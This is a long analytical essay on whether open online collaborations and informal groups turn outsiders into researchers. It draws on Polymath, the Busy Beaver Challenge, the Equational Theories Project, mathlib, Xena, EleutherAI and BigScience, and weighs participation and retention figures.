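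The same researchers found that the number of posts in a day grew roughly as the number of participants raised to the power 1.46, so a day with twice as many participants had about 2.75 times as many posts. They took this as a sign that occasional contributors stimulate the core group. That may be so, but a promising idea would also attract onlookers and make the regulars write more on the same day.

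They then looked for posts that introduced mathematical terms that were new to the discussion and came up again later. In Polymath1, 4 and 8, the most active people wrote more of these posts than expected, but in Polymath5 the occasional contributors did. New vocabulary is only a rough sign of a new idea, but these results suggest that the people who write the most don't always change the direction of the work.

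Part of the imbalance probably comes from how hard the problems are. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares the research projects with four "mini-polymaths", which used the same format for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Dozens of people took part in both, but a few people contributed a substantially larger share of the research discussions. Olympiad problems need little background, so more people can start on them. But the research projects also lasted weeks or months rather than hours or days, which gave casual participants more time to drop out.

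### What the leaders did

Gowers and Tao were the most prolific commenters in Polymath1, and they also organised it. They summarised progress, decided when to split a thread and said which ideas looked promising. *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions’* (Barany, 2010) argues that these judgements strongly influenced what participants worked on. More than 20 comments arrived a day, so somebody had to pick out the useful ones.

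Cranshaw suggested that Gowers's and Tao's fame also helped, since few graduate students otherwise get to work with two Fields medallists. Tao thought a project needed someone willing to spend a fair amount of time and energy keeping the discussion coherent, but that this person didn't have to be a leading mathematician. Fame was not enough for Polymath5, which Gowers also started. It went quiet by the end of 2012 with its problem unsolved. Tao's view is harder to test, because the two best-known successes, Polymath1 and Polymath8, both had a Fields medallist in charge.

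Leading a project also takes a lot of time. Tao spent several months on the first phase of Polymath8, and shelved another research project as the Polymath work took up more of his time. In a field short of experienced researchers, the time they spend leading has to be weighed against whatever the newcomers add.

### Six publications from sixteen projects

By 2022, six of the sixteen numbered Polymath projects (38%) had led to peer-reviewed publications. The Polymath wiki lists failed projects as well as successful ones, so survivorship bias affects this figure less than most.

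| Outcome by 2022 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Published results | Polymath1, 4, 8, 14, 15 |
| Went quiet, but Tao used its results to solve the problem in 2015 | Polymath5 |
| Stalled, but a mathematician used some of its ideas in a separate paper | Polymath7 |
| No peer-reviewed publication counted | Polymath2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 16 |

The count of six includes Polymath5, though Tao solved that problem in his own paper. Leaving it out would give five, while adding Polymath7 to the six would give seven. It is hard to say whether any of these is a good success rate, because nobody records the many problems that mathematicians give up on in private.

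The successes also varied in size. Participants in Polymath14 solved their problem in five days. Participants in Polymath4 looked for a fast way to find large primes without using chance. They published a modest partial result but did not beat the best existing method.

The last project on the wiki began in April 2018. Kittur told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that the format hadn't become mainstream because the first project was "a bit of a perfect storm", at a time when people were trying new ways to work together online. Barany, writing after only the first few projects, thought the later ones had succeeded or failed depending on whether organisers and contributors kept taking part.

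### Why Polymath8 kept going and Polymath7 stalled

The primes 11 and 13 differ by 2, and mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes do. In May 2013, Yitang Zhang proved the weaker result that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million. Zhang had not tried to make the number as small as possible. Other mathematicians began lowering it within weeks, and in June they turned the effort into Polymath8.

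| Bound on the gap | How it was reached |
|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof, May 2013 |
| 59,470,640 | Small adjustments, before the project officially began |
| About 390,000 | Better use of an existing method for detecting primes, early June |
| Under 7,000 | Daily improvements by several groups, end of June |
| 4,680 | End of the first phase |
| 600 | James Maynard's separate method, late 2013 |
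| 246 | Second phase, combining Maynard's method with the group's work, 2014 |

Part of the work, finding a closely spaced set of whole numbers for Zhang's method, needed little knowledge of primes. For every prime p, the set must miss at least one remainder on division by p. The set 0, 2, 6 qualifies, but 0, 2, 4 does not, because dividing its members by 3 gives all three possible remainders. The distance from the smallest member to the largest becomes the bound on the gap. Zhang needed 3,500,000 numbers, and by the end of the first phase the group needed only 632, which fit into a span of 4,680.

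One group searched for narrower sets by computer. Others reduced the number k or improved the estimates it depended on. Each group passed its results to the next, so anyone who improved one step could see the final number fall, sometimes the same day. The paper from the first phase was 163 pages long, but nobody had to understand all of it during the work.

Polymath7, which began in June 2012, was about the "hot spots" conjecture for triangles with three acute angles. Roughly, the conjecture is that if someone heats a plate of that shape unevenly and insulates it, the hottest point will end up on the edge. The project started with promising ideas and plenty of activity, but the participants met obstacles they couldn't overcome, and too few of them kept working on it. They also had no number to improve in the meantime, so when an idea removed one difficulty, it was hard to tell how much closer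 they were to a proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a research scientist at MIT who joined Polymath8 through the computer search, credited its success to a famous problem, a measurable goal, nearly independent parts and a capable leader. He did not call these necessary, and Polymath1 suggests that at least two weren't, since it had no numerical score and most attempts to divide its main proof among separate threads failed. A numerical goal was also not sufficient, since Polymath10 aimed to improve a bound in combinatorics but had no publication by 2022.

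Polymath1 and Polymath8 both had unusually good reason to expect success. Gowers was looking for a new proof of a known theorem, and the Polymath8 group started from a working proof with obvious room for improvement. The Olympiad problems also had known solutions, and participants solved every one. Pease and colleagues argue that the unsuccessful projects failed for lack of a mathematical breakthrough, not because of the format. But if the format works best when no breakthrough is needed, using it well depends largely on choosing the right problem.

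The biggest advance after Zhang's came from outside the group. Maynard had recently been a graduate student working on related questions, and he avoided anything too close to Polymath8 so as not to compete with it. He then found a simpler method that gave a bound of 600 without the hardest part of the group's work. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. The project still made public some results that might otherwise have been lost. Philippe Michel, a professor in Lausanne, said that he and three colleagues would probably have forgotten about one of their technical improvements without a project to give it to.

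### Careers and credit

*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (D.H.J. Polymath, 2014) has the best information about who took part. It collects short accounts by ten participants and onlookers. The eight who had contributed mathematics all held academic or research posts, from postdoctoral fellow to full professor. The other two, an undergraduate and a postdoctoral researcher in another branch of mathematics, had only watched. Ten volunteers are not a representative sample, but the pattern fits what Gowers and others reported about Polymath1.

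The accounts also describe how non-specialists joined. Sutherland and Wouter Castryck, a postdoctoral researcher, started with the search for narrow sets. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor (not the Michael Nielsen who wrote about Polymath1), started by correcting small errors and asking questions, and became a full contributor only in the second phase. Several of them found it uncomfortable to make mistakes in public, and colleagues told Pace Nielsen they were impressed by his bravery.

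He and Maynard both worried that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit for work under a collective name. But Gergely Harcos, a more senior mathematician, got more attention for Polymath8 than for his other work. The participants had meant to publish the retrospective as D.H.J. Polymath too, but the journal asked for their real names.

Little is known about what happened to participants later. Maynard received a Fields Medal in 2022, but he was working on gaps between primes before Polymath8 began. By 2010, Gowers was reporting useful contributions to newer projects from a teacher, a priest who had competed in the Mathematical Olympiad as a child, and someone with a mathematics doctorate who worked in computing. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of them went on to do more research. Most of the other participants whose careers are known were already researchers, so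 for them the share "who would not have come anyway" in the formula for researchers added must be close to zero. The projects may have made them more productive, but that is different from adding researchers.

### Does watching research teach students?

In the first week of Polymath1, Nielsen predicted that many beginning research students would learn from it. He wrote that students often imagine research depends on great leaps of insight, whereas the comments showed excellent mathematicians following small leads, most of which failed. Gowers thought the threads might be the first complete record, including dead ends, of how people had solved a serious research problem.

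The prediction is plausible, but the evidence is mostly personal accounts. Andrew Gibson, the undergraduate who wrote about Polymath8, studied some of the background in a weekly seminar with classmates and a professor at the University of Memphis. He still couldn't follow most of the proof, but he could explain important theorems he hadn't known before. He also felt he had seen what professional research was like. The seminar may have taught him more than the blog did, although he says the project was the reason for holding it. Gibson suspected that many other students had followed the project without commenting. If he was right, the comment counts leave out most of the people who might have learned something.

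The studies that Pease and colleagues review examine the discussions and their contributors, not what readers learned. Kloumann and colleagues came closest to testing readers, though for another purpose. They asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the comments that Polymath participants had marked as highlights. The task was difficult for the best computer models, although they beat simple baselines, and the students did about as well as those models. A student reading alone may therefore struggle to tell an important step from a dead end, at least until someone writes a summary.

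David Roberts, a postdoctoral researcher who watched Polymath8, showed his first-year algebra class comments posted that same day and explained how people were using eigenvectors and symmetric matrices, which the class was learning about, to study primes. CrowdMath, a later version of the format for school students, has them work on problems themselves.

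## Can people without credentials produce proofs that experts trust?

In the Polymath projects, well-known mathematicians read the comments and judged which arguments were sound. A stranger with a long proof rarely gets that much attention, as some of the hobbyists on Bloom's site have found. Contributors to the Busy Beaver Challenge, an open collaboration that began in 2022, avoided this problem by producing a proof that experts accepted because they could check it by computer. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and the one who completed the main proof goes only by the username mxdys.

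### The fifth Busy Beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a blank entry in its table.

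In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the most steps a machine with n states can take before it halts, starting from a tape of all zeros. This maximum is the nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n). With one state, a machine either halts on its first step or moves along the tape in the same direction forever, reading one zero after another, so BB(1) is 1. The next three values are 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is BB(5), someone had to show that every other five-state machine either halts by then or never halts.

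Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine whether every machine halts. For some machines, the question is tied to a famous problem. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Nobody knew whether some five-state machine might pose an equally hard problem, and Allen Brady, who had settled BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, call it surprising and lucky that none does. About a dozen six-state machines already appear to be that hard, so the volunteers succeeded partly because they had chosen the largest size that people could finish.

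### Dividing up 181 million machines

There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but most differ only in entries that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table, runs the machine, and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. It also skips tables that are identical except for their state names. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student in computer science, set up the project's website with a database of machines that still needed a proof. Contributors wrote deciders, which are programs that take a machine and output "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". If one decider could not settle a machine, it could be run through others. The site showed how many machines were left, and Blanchard and colleagues think this encouraged people to take part, much as the shrinking bound probably did in Polymath8.

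Stérin, in *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, gives this breakdown of the finished proof:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine briefly and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 |
| Three more specialised deciders | 6,617 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Reduction to a machine with a standard first step | 14 |

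(Stérin calls the breakdown approximate, and the rows add up to ten fewer than the total.)

The second method in the table collects short stretches of tape that might appear as the machine runs, then allows every combination of them. The combinations include many situations the machine will never reach. But if none of the allowed situations leads to a halt, the machine can't halt. Nathan Fenner wrote this decider from a technique in a 2003 program by Georgi Georgiev. Another contributor, savask, had worked out the technique by studying the program's code.

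The last 13 machines needed separate arguments. The strangest was Skelet #1, named after Georgiev's nickname. Shawn Ligocki and Pavel Kropitz built a special simulator to show that it starts repeating itself after more than 10⁵¹ steps, with each repetition lasting over 8 billion steps. According to *When Will This End?* in Communications of the ACM, the formal proof for this machine took more than 1,600 lines, and the proof for another took almost 7,000.

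### How a stranger's proof won acceptance

Earlier Busy Beaver results had depended on trusting the author. Brady, who published the value of BB(4) in 1983, examined the last undecided machines on long printouts and wrote that he had established "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. Georgiev's program left only 43 five-state machines undecided, but others struggled to confirm this because its roughly 6,000 lines of code had no documentation. In 2008 Joachim Hertel reported that he had settled 900 machines by hand and had 100 left, but Blanchard and colleagues could not find the 900 proofs or the code.

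The Busy Beaver Challenge had stricter rules. Before the group accepted a decider, a second contributor had to write the algorithm independently and get the same results, and someone had to supply a written proof that it was correct. Neither job required a degree or a proof assistant, and contributors used whatever programming language they liked. So formal checking can't be what first attracted most of them.

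A few enthusiasts wrote the formal proofs. Fenner began verifying deciders in 2022, and Maja Kądziołka soon did the same in Coq (now Rocq). Kądziołka and Jason Yuen also wrote Coq proofs for 12 of the 13 stubborn machines. In spring 2024 mxdys, a newcomer, released a Coq proof that combined the group's work with new deciders. It generated all 181 million machines inside Coq, which other contributors had thought would be too slow. The first version left 82 machines undecided, the second left one, and the proof was complete by May.

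The main proof in *Coq-BB5* (mxdys, 2024) is 27,274 lines long, but a reader has to check only a 121-line file with the definitions and the theorem. In its short review record, two Coq experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, agree that the formal statement means BB(5) = 47,176,870. They found that the proof used one extra axiom, the standard one that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. Coq experts also looked for signs that the proof exploited a bug in the software. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

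The group still uses the same arrangement for six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 a user called fifi_49513 claimed to have proved that one of these machines never halts, and that mxdys confirmed it in Rocq the next day. Neither had to know who the other was. On the Erdős site, by contrast, Liam Price has had to rely on Kevin Barreto to find experts willing to read his proofs.

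Formal checking works the same way when the author is an AI model. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, shared a November example from the group's wiki. svennik-alt-account had used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative to the usual set theory, is inconsistent. The proof included a new result in logic. OpenAI's model produced the idea, and Anthropic's Claude translated it into Lean.

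### From 47,000 visitors to 19 contributors

The project has unusually good participation figures, which fit the first steps of the formula for researchers added. bbchallenge's *BB(5) in 5 minutes*, a set of slides, gives these totals:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the website | 47,000 | – |
| Joined the Discord chat server | More than 1,000 | About 2% |
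| Contributed actively | About 50 | About 5% |
| Had work in the Coq proof | 19 | 38% |

If "trying" means contributing actively, about 0.11% of visitors tried and 38% of those produced something:

47,000 × 0.11% × 38% ≈ 19

The share of visitors who tried depends heavily on what counts as trying. If posting on the server counts, about 400 people had tried by September 2025, which is 0.85% of visitors, and about 5% of them succeeded. Website visitors are also a rough measure of people reached, because one person with two devices may count twice.

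The formula's last two shares, the people who stayed and the people who would not have come otherwise, are harder to estimate. The BB(5) paper has 19 named authors, probably mostly the same people as the 19 in the slides. Georgiev, Ligocki, Kropitz and Dan Briggs had all worked on Busy Beaver problems before 2022. Forster and Zimmermann were already Coq experts, and Stérin founded the project. That leaves 12 people whom the project could have turned into researchers, and nobody has published what all 12 did afterward.

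The clearest case of someone staying is mxdys, who was still settling six-state machines in September 2026, more than two years after the proof. Anonymity makes it easier to take part, but it also makes retention harder to measure. Because mxdys is anonymous, the project may have brought an outsider into research or only given a professional a hobby.

Blanchard and colleagues describe most contributors as software workers or students with no academic affiliation, and think more than half are under 30, though these are the organisers' impressions, not survey results. One contributor, Ligocki, is a data engineer at a Cornell University centre that studies birds, and has searched for record-breaking machines for 20 years. Most contributors have never met. The organisers believe allowing anonymity put people at ease, but many newcomers said the constant, disorderly discussion overwhelmed them.

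At least one person joined because of the result. Katelyn Doucette, a computer science undergraduate at Virginia Tech, read about the BB(5) proof in a magazine and began visiting the chat server. In May 2025 she found a six-state machine that runs longer before halting than all but one known at the time. Her discovery led others to examine similar machines, and mxdys broke the record twice the next month. Doucette told Quanta Magazine, in *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), that she had "been kind of hooked". As a computer science student, she might have gone into research by another route. But she isn't among the 19, so a count that stops when a project reaches its goal can miss people who join because it succeeded.

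These newcomers have plenty left to do. The list of undecided six-state machines fell from about 1,214 in September 2025 to 797 a year later, and AI systems produced many of the latest solutions. But the group doesn't expect to decide them all. One of the machines, Antihydra, halts only if a certain simple sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. It almost certainly never halts, but proving that would probably require a breakthrough on a problem like the Collatz conjecture, unsolved since 1937.

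### Twenty-two million implications

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, shortly after the BB(5) announcement, and built it around a proof assistant from the start. Participants studied laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for any operation that combines two things into one. There are 4,694 such laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the participants asked whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

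A single counterexample is enough to answer no. For example, let x ◇ y be the average of x and y. This operation obeys the law above because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1, so the operation breaks the associative law, under which the position of the brackets makes no difference. The first law doesn't imply the second.

Most of the work was easy to automate. A set of 524 small operations, each defined by a table of results, refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Only 10,657 of the true implications needed direct proofs, because the rest follow by chaining implications or reversing the order of the operation. As in the Busy Beaver Challenge, no general method worked for a few cases. About two dozen false implications needed special constructions, and the hardest took several people several months and over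 4,000 lines of Lean.

Organisers posted tasks, and anyone could claim one with a comment. Software made sure only one person held each task. The contributor then submitted Lean code, software checked the proofs automatically, and a reviewer looked over the result before adding it to the project. On an earlier formalisation project, Tao had kept the list of tasks by hand. The team formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated version.

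The participants answered all 22 million questions by 14 April 2025, after about seven months. When they asked the same questions about finite sets only, they left one implication and its mirror image unresolved.

*The Equational Theories Project* describes the academic and professional backgrounds of the project's more than fifty contributors as diverse but doesn't give a breakdown, so the project is weaker evidence about outsiders than the Busy Beaver Challenge. The paper's 34 authors include Tao and Pace Nielsen, who returned to open collaboration about a decade after Polymath8.

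Lean let the project accept proofs from strangers, but the project still needed experienced people to run it. The participants' main advice is to recruit organisers before inviting the public. Their team was small at the start and made some design choices that it couldn't easily reverse. For instance, they developed a theory of one kind of algebraic object before noticing that Lean's standard library already had it. The organisers welcomed newcomers, created tasks, repaired the automation, reviewed code and helped people who were stuck. The paper compares their role to that of a principal investigator or senior postdoctoral researcher on a large experiment.

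### Who stays in mathlib, and who reviews

Both projects had a definite goal, so they provide little evidence about whether people stay for many years. Lean's standard library, mathlib, has been growing since 2017 and is one of the few open mathematical projects old enough to provide more. It is a shared collection of definitions and theorems that others can use in their own proofs. By 2025 it had 1.9 million lines, according to *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025).

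*The Lean mathematical library* (2019) names 73 people who had contributed to the library by October 2019. Three of them, Baanen, Johan Commelin and Bryan Gin-ge Chen, are among the six people who wrote *Growing Mathlib*. Two more, Mario Carneiro and Floris van Doorn (not the Wouter van Doorn of the Erdős site), co-wrote the Equational Theories paper. So at least 5 of the 73, or 7%, were still active in the field about six years later. The true share is almost certainly higher, because this count includes only people who co-wrote one of those two later papers. Mathlib's public record of changes could provide a better figure.

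The five also can't show how many outsiders stayed. Two long-term contributors, Baanen and Commelin, now work at the Lean FRO, an organisation that develops Lean. *Growing Mathlib* has six authors, and only Chen lists no institution.

Mathlib's contributors have increased faster than its maintainers, who make the final decision on each change. Rothgang counted 650 contributors and 26 maintainers in an undated talk, *Growing mathlib*, and 770 and 28 in a later one, *Introduction to Mathlib*. Those are increases of 18% and 8%. The contributor totals presumably include people who have left, but maintainers were already under strain in 2020, when Lewis warned in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* that rapid growth "has threatened to overwhelm" them.

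Lean checks the proofs, but reviewers still have to decide whether a definition is good, whether a theorem is general enough and where it belongs. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* calls the review queue the main constraint on the library's growth, with about 300 proposed changes waiting. The initiative aimed by September 2026 to answer 90% of submissions within a week.

Newcomers also learn through review, so a long queue slows training as well as growth. The community has reduced the load in two ways. Programs called linters catch common mistakes and style errors as people write, which teaches beginners the rules and leaves reviewers free for harder questions. Experienced contributors can also recommend a change before a maintainer sees it. Rothgang (2025) reported in *Scaling mathlib* that they did this for about a third of accepted changes. This gives people a role between contributing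 and running the project, a step the Polymath blogs never had.

### What people still have to judge

A formal statement can differ from what its author meant, as subtraction in Lean shows. When one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) is subtracted from another, Lean replaces any negative result with zero, so 1 − 2 = 0. Suppose someone asks whether there are positive whole numbers x and y with x² − 2y² = 0. In ordinary mathematics there are none, because the square root of 2 is irrational, but in Lean x = 1 and y = 1 is a solution. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype linter that warns about this kind of subtraction, but a person still has to decide what question was intended.

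Such mistakes are easier to find in a short statement. The BB(5) theorem needs only the definitions of a tape, a table and a step, which is why 121 lines were enough. A theorem in a more technical area may depend on hundreds of definitions, and only a specialist can tell whether they are right. Newcomers then still need an expert to check the definitions, but this takes much less time than reading the whole proof.

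Errors can also enter through the software around the proof assistant. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean checked about 600,000 implications directly, and ordinary programs derived the remaining millions from those. The participants also used separate checking tools in case a person or an AI system submitted a proof that exploited a loophole. They warn that a small programming mistake could have generated many false conjectures and wasted volunteers' time without Lean detecting it.

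Software also cannot decide which questions are worth asking. Stérin chose a problem that researchers had been working on for decades. Tao's project grew out of a question on the website MathOverflow, and its organisers picked the question because many people could work on it at once. Both questions also had exact formal statements, which most experiments, including those in alignment research, lack.

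Deciding what is worth keeping has become more pressing for mathlib as AI tools help increase the number of proposed changes. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Commelin, called "merely true", to send AI-generated work to a separate library.

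## Do informal study groups and volunteer laboratories train researchers?

Newcomers to mathlib learn mainly from reviewers' comments on their code. A study group or volunteer laboratory can offer more, because its members meet regularly and watch experienced people choose problems and get unstuck. Several such groups trained people who became researchers. But experts founded most of these groups, so they support the idea that people can learn research without universities less strongly than they seem to.

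### Four groups of mathematicians

In the 1930s, mathematicians in Lwów worked on problems for hours at the Scottish Café after seminars, writing in pencil on the marble tabletops. Stefan Banach, Stanisław Mazur and Stanisław Ulam came most often, and the Scottish Book grew out of these sessions. Banach had entered research years before the café circle formed, through a chance meeting with an expert. In 1916, when he had no degree, the established mathematician Hugo Steinhaus overheard him talking about mathematics in a park in Kraków and began working with him. By 1920, Banach had a job at Lwów Polytechnic. The younger regulars at the café were mostly students or junior staff. Ulam and Mark Kac left for the United States before the war and had long careers there. The war ended the circle, and German forces murdered several of Lwów's professors.

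Nicolas Bourbaki is the pen name of a group of French mathematicians who began meeting in a Paris café in December 1934 to write a modern textbook on analysis. The founders were about 30 or younger. They had all studied at the École Normale Supérieure, France's most selective college for future academics, and most already taught at universities. At meetings, one member read a draft aloud while the others interrupted and criticised it. Another member then rewrote it, and a chapter could go through several rounds of this. To recruit members, the group invited promising young mathematicians as "guinea pigs" and watched whether they joined in the argument. Members Laurent Schwartz, Jean-Pierre Serre and Alexander Grothendieck received Fields Medals, but Bourbaki had picked them because they were already exceptional.

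The Jewish People's University in Moscow taught people who had been shut out of MekhMat, the mathematics department of Moscow State University. In the 1970s, MekhMat's examiners failed Jewish applicants by giving them impossible or ambiguous questions in the oral exam. *Bella Abramovna Subbotovskaya and the "Jewish People's University"* (Szpiro, 2007) reports that in 1979, among applicants from the city's leading mathematics and physics schools, MekhMat admitted 40 of the 47 who were not Jewish (85%) but only 6 of the 40 with Jewish names (15%). Rejected Jewish applicants could study applied mathematics at places like the Institute of Railway Engineers, but had little hope of learning pure mathematics.

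Bella Subbotovskaya, a MekhMat graduate who did programming and calculations for technical institutes, started classes in her flat in the autumn of 1978. About a dozen students came at first, and about 90 in the second year. They covered the first two years of the MekhMat curriculum, with three lectures and a seminar on Saturdays. Altogether 21 people taught there unpaid, including established mathematicians such as Dmitry Fuchs. A MekhMat professor designed the first course. In the summer of 1982, police arrested two of the organisers and a student. The KGB, the Soviet security service, questioned Subbotovskaya several times, and one night that September a truck hit and killed her. Szpiro thinks it looked like a KGB killing. The classes stopped the following spring.

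About 350 people had studied there, and about 100 of them counted as "graduates". Szpiro writes that some became professional mathematicians, mostly in the United States and Israel, but doesn't say how many. Many of the students had come from specialist schools, and MekhMat had rejected them for reasons unrelated to ability. Studying there probably made a large difference, because these students were able and had few other ways to learn the subject. For the same reason, other groups shouldn't expect similar results.

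### The Xena Project's numbers

In *Professor Kevin Buzzard, Professor of Pure Mathematics, Mathematics*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes the Xena Project, which he runs, as an informal computer club. Its members learn to write proofs in Lean. In September 2017 he emailed 250 incoming students, inviting them to Thursday evening meetings. He was still learning Lean himself, and shortly before the first meeting he was asking strangers online how to prove that 2 is not equal to 1.

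Buzzard (2019) reports in *Using Lean with undergraduate mathematicians* that 50 students came to the first meeting, and by Christmas he had about eight core members and a few hangers-on. The next October, 70 came. By January, the new core was about six first-year students and one second-year, plus the earlier regulars. Eight students had contributed to mathlib by then, two of them substantially. Eight is about 7% of the roughly 120 people at the two opening meetings.

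The two main contributors, Kenny Lau and Chris Hughes, were soon teaching other people. Lau had sent Buzzard 349 lines of Lean within weeks of the first meeting, and Buzzard noticed that students found Hughes more helpful than Buzzard himself on technical questions. In a club with one professor, a few quick learners can greatly increase the help available to everyone else.

In the summer of 2018, Buzzard used a £35,000 university grant to pay for 20 eight-week student projects and for a researcher to study his teaching. Some of the paid students barely turned up, while some unpaid ones came anyway. Many people had applied, and apart from Hughes, Buzzard chose the students "pretty randomly". This is close to a lottery, which would be the best way to measure a programme's effect. Someone with the list of applicants could still check whether those who got a place did more mathematics afterwards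 than those who did not.

There is less evidence on what students learned. *Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN* (Thoma and Iannone, 2021) compared 36 proofs by first-year students at a British university, some of whom had taken part in Lean workshops. The workshops were voluntary, so any difference may come from who chose to attend.

By 2022 Buzzard was running a week-long summer workshop for about 30 undergraduates, which cost more than £1,000 per student, mostly for travel and accommodation. In *Xena summer workshop 2022*, Buzzard (2022) says that in his experience many students work on a project for the week and then forget it. But Amelia, a doctoral student who gave a talk there, is apparently Amelia Livingston, the new second-year at the Thursday club in 2018. Buzzard has since won a grant for a research group with four postgraduate researchers, according to Felix, Imperial's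 student newspaper. The club seems to have helped lead, over several years, to an ordinary university research group.

CrowdMath, the school version of Polymath, has also led to published papers, but no figures seem to exist on what its participants did next.

### A chat server that built language models

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI on Discord in July 2020, with no professor in charge. They wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that spring but not released. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that the group hadn't expected to get very far, but that it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

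Training a large model takes expensive hardware, which the volunteers got without paying. Leahy already had access to Google's AI chips through a research programme, and in January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered graphics processors. In return, CoreWeave wanted prominent public thanks, a smaller version of the model that would be easier to run, and the public release of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

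| Release | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | New Year 2021 | 800 gigabytes of text for training models |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion weights, about as good as the GPT-3 version of similar size |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion weights |
| Pythia | December 2022 | A family of models, from 19 million to 13 billion weights, for studying how models change during training |

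A volunteer group trained GPT-NeoX-20B on donated hardware. When the model came out, it was the largest English language model that anyone could download. Biderman later told a US Senate forum, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, that no American university had yet trained a model of that size.

Anyone could join the server, read the project channels and offer to help. Phang and colleagues say, though only as anecdote, that they saw people with minimal computer science backgrounds become core contributors or lead projects within weeks. The first retrospective gives examples of rapid progress. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started by reading without posting, and about five months later was helping to develop GPT-NeoX and writing papers. Shivanshu Purohit found a first stable job largely thanks to friends from the server, and by 2023 was one of three people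 in charge of EleutherAI. But the group collected these accounts from members who had stayed, so they leave out people who looked around and left.

An early FAQ from EleutherAI told beginners that they were welcome to read along on its server but should go elsewhere for introductory material. EleutherAI still asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe. The founders did not demand credentials, but in practice people needed to be able to program or to teach themselves quickly. There is now a more structured route for people with little research experience. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* describes a five-week online programme each summer in which experienced researchers mentor them.

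### Why the volunteers left

EleutherAI nearly ended in 2022, just after releasing its largest model. Its second retrospective describes a lull from April to July so long that members sometimes wondered if the group was over. Several leaders had taken jobs elsewhere. The remaining members joined more active projects outside the group's server, which left even less happening on it.

Leahy had concluded that people won't do boring work unless you pay them. He and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment research organisation that soon had 18 full-time staff. Gao joined OpenAI to continue his alignment research, and Ben Wang, who had announced GPT-J, went there to work on language models. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who knew how to generate images from text.

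Stella Biderman stayed and concluded, much as Leahy had, that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. She spent the summer planning a non-profit institute, helped contributors find part-time funding, and persuaded people to run projects on the server again. Stability AI, which had hired away many of the members, also gave critical support to the recovery.

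EleutherAI's institute opened in early 2023. Its members had written 28 papers in the previous 18 months, and EleutherAI announced that over twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* took this to mean that 20 scientists could work full time for EleutherAI. But EleutherAI didn't say in the announcement who employed them, and some may have worked for other organisations. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and counts over 200 papers in total.

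Some EleutherAI contributors were already on their way into research, such as Jason Phang, who was a doctoral student at New York University. Twenty full-time researchers would be a very good result for a chat server if all of them had been newcomers, but EleutherAI hasn't said how many were. It also hasn't said how many people joined the server, so its figures aren't enough to use the formula for researchers added.

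The departures also show that retention can differ greatly between a group and its field. Gao, Leahy and Black stopped leading EleutherAI but stayed in alignment research. An organiser who counted only the people still active on the server would have recorded the summer of 2022 as a severe loss.

### BigScience and ML Collective

BigScience was more formal and much larger than EleutherAI. Its volunteers worked from May 2021 to July 2022 to train BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion weights. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French state provided supercomputer time. In *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) interviewed the project's leaders and found that members typically wanted to gain skills or work on problems they couldn't work on in their jobs. Members joined working groups on topics such as data, law and evaluation.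 *BLOOM* (2022) lists 30 of these groups.

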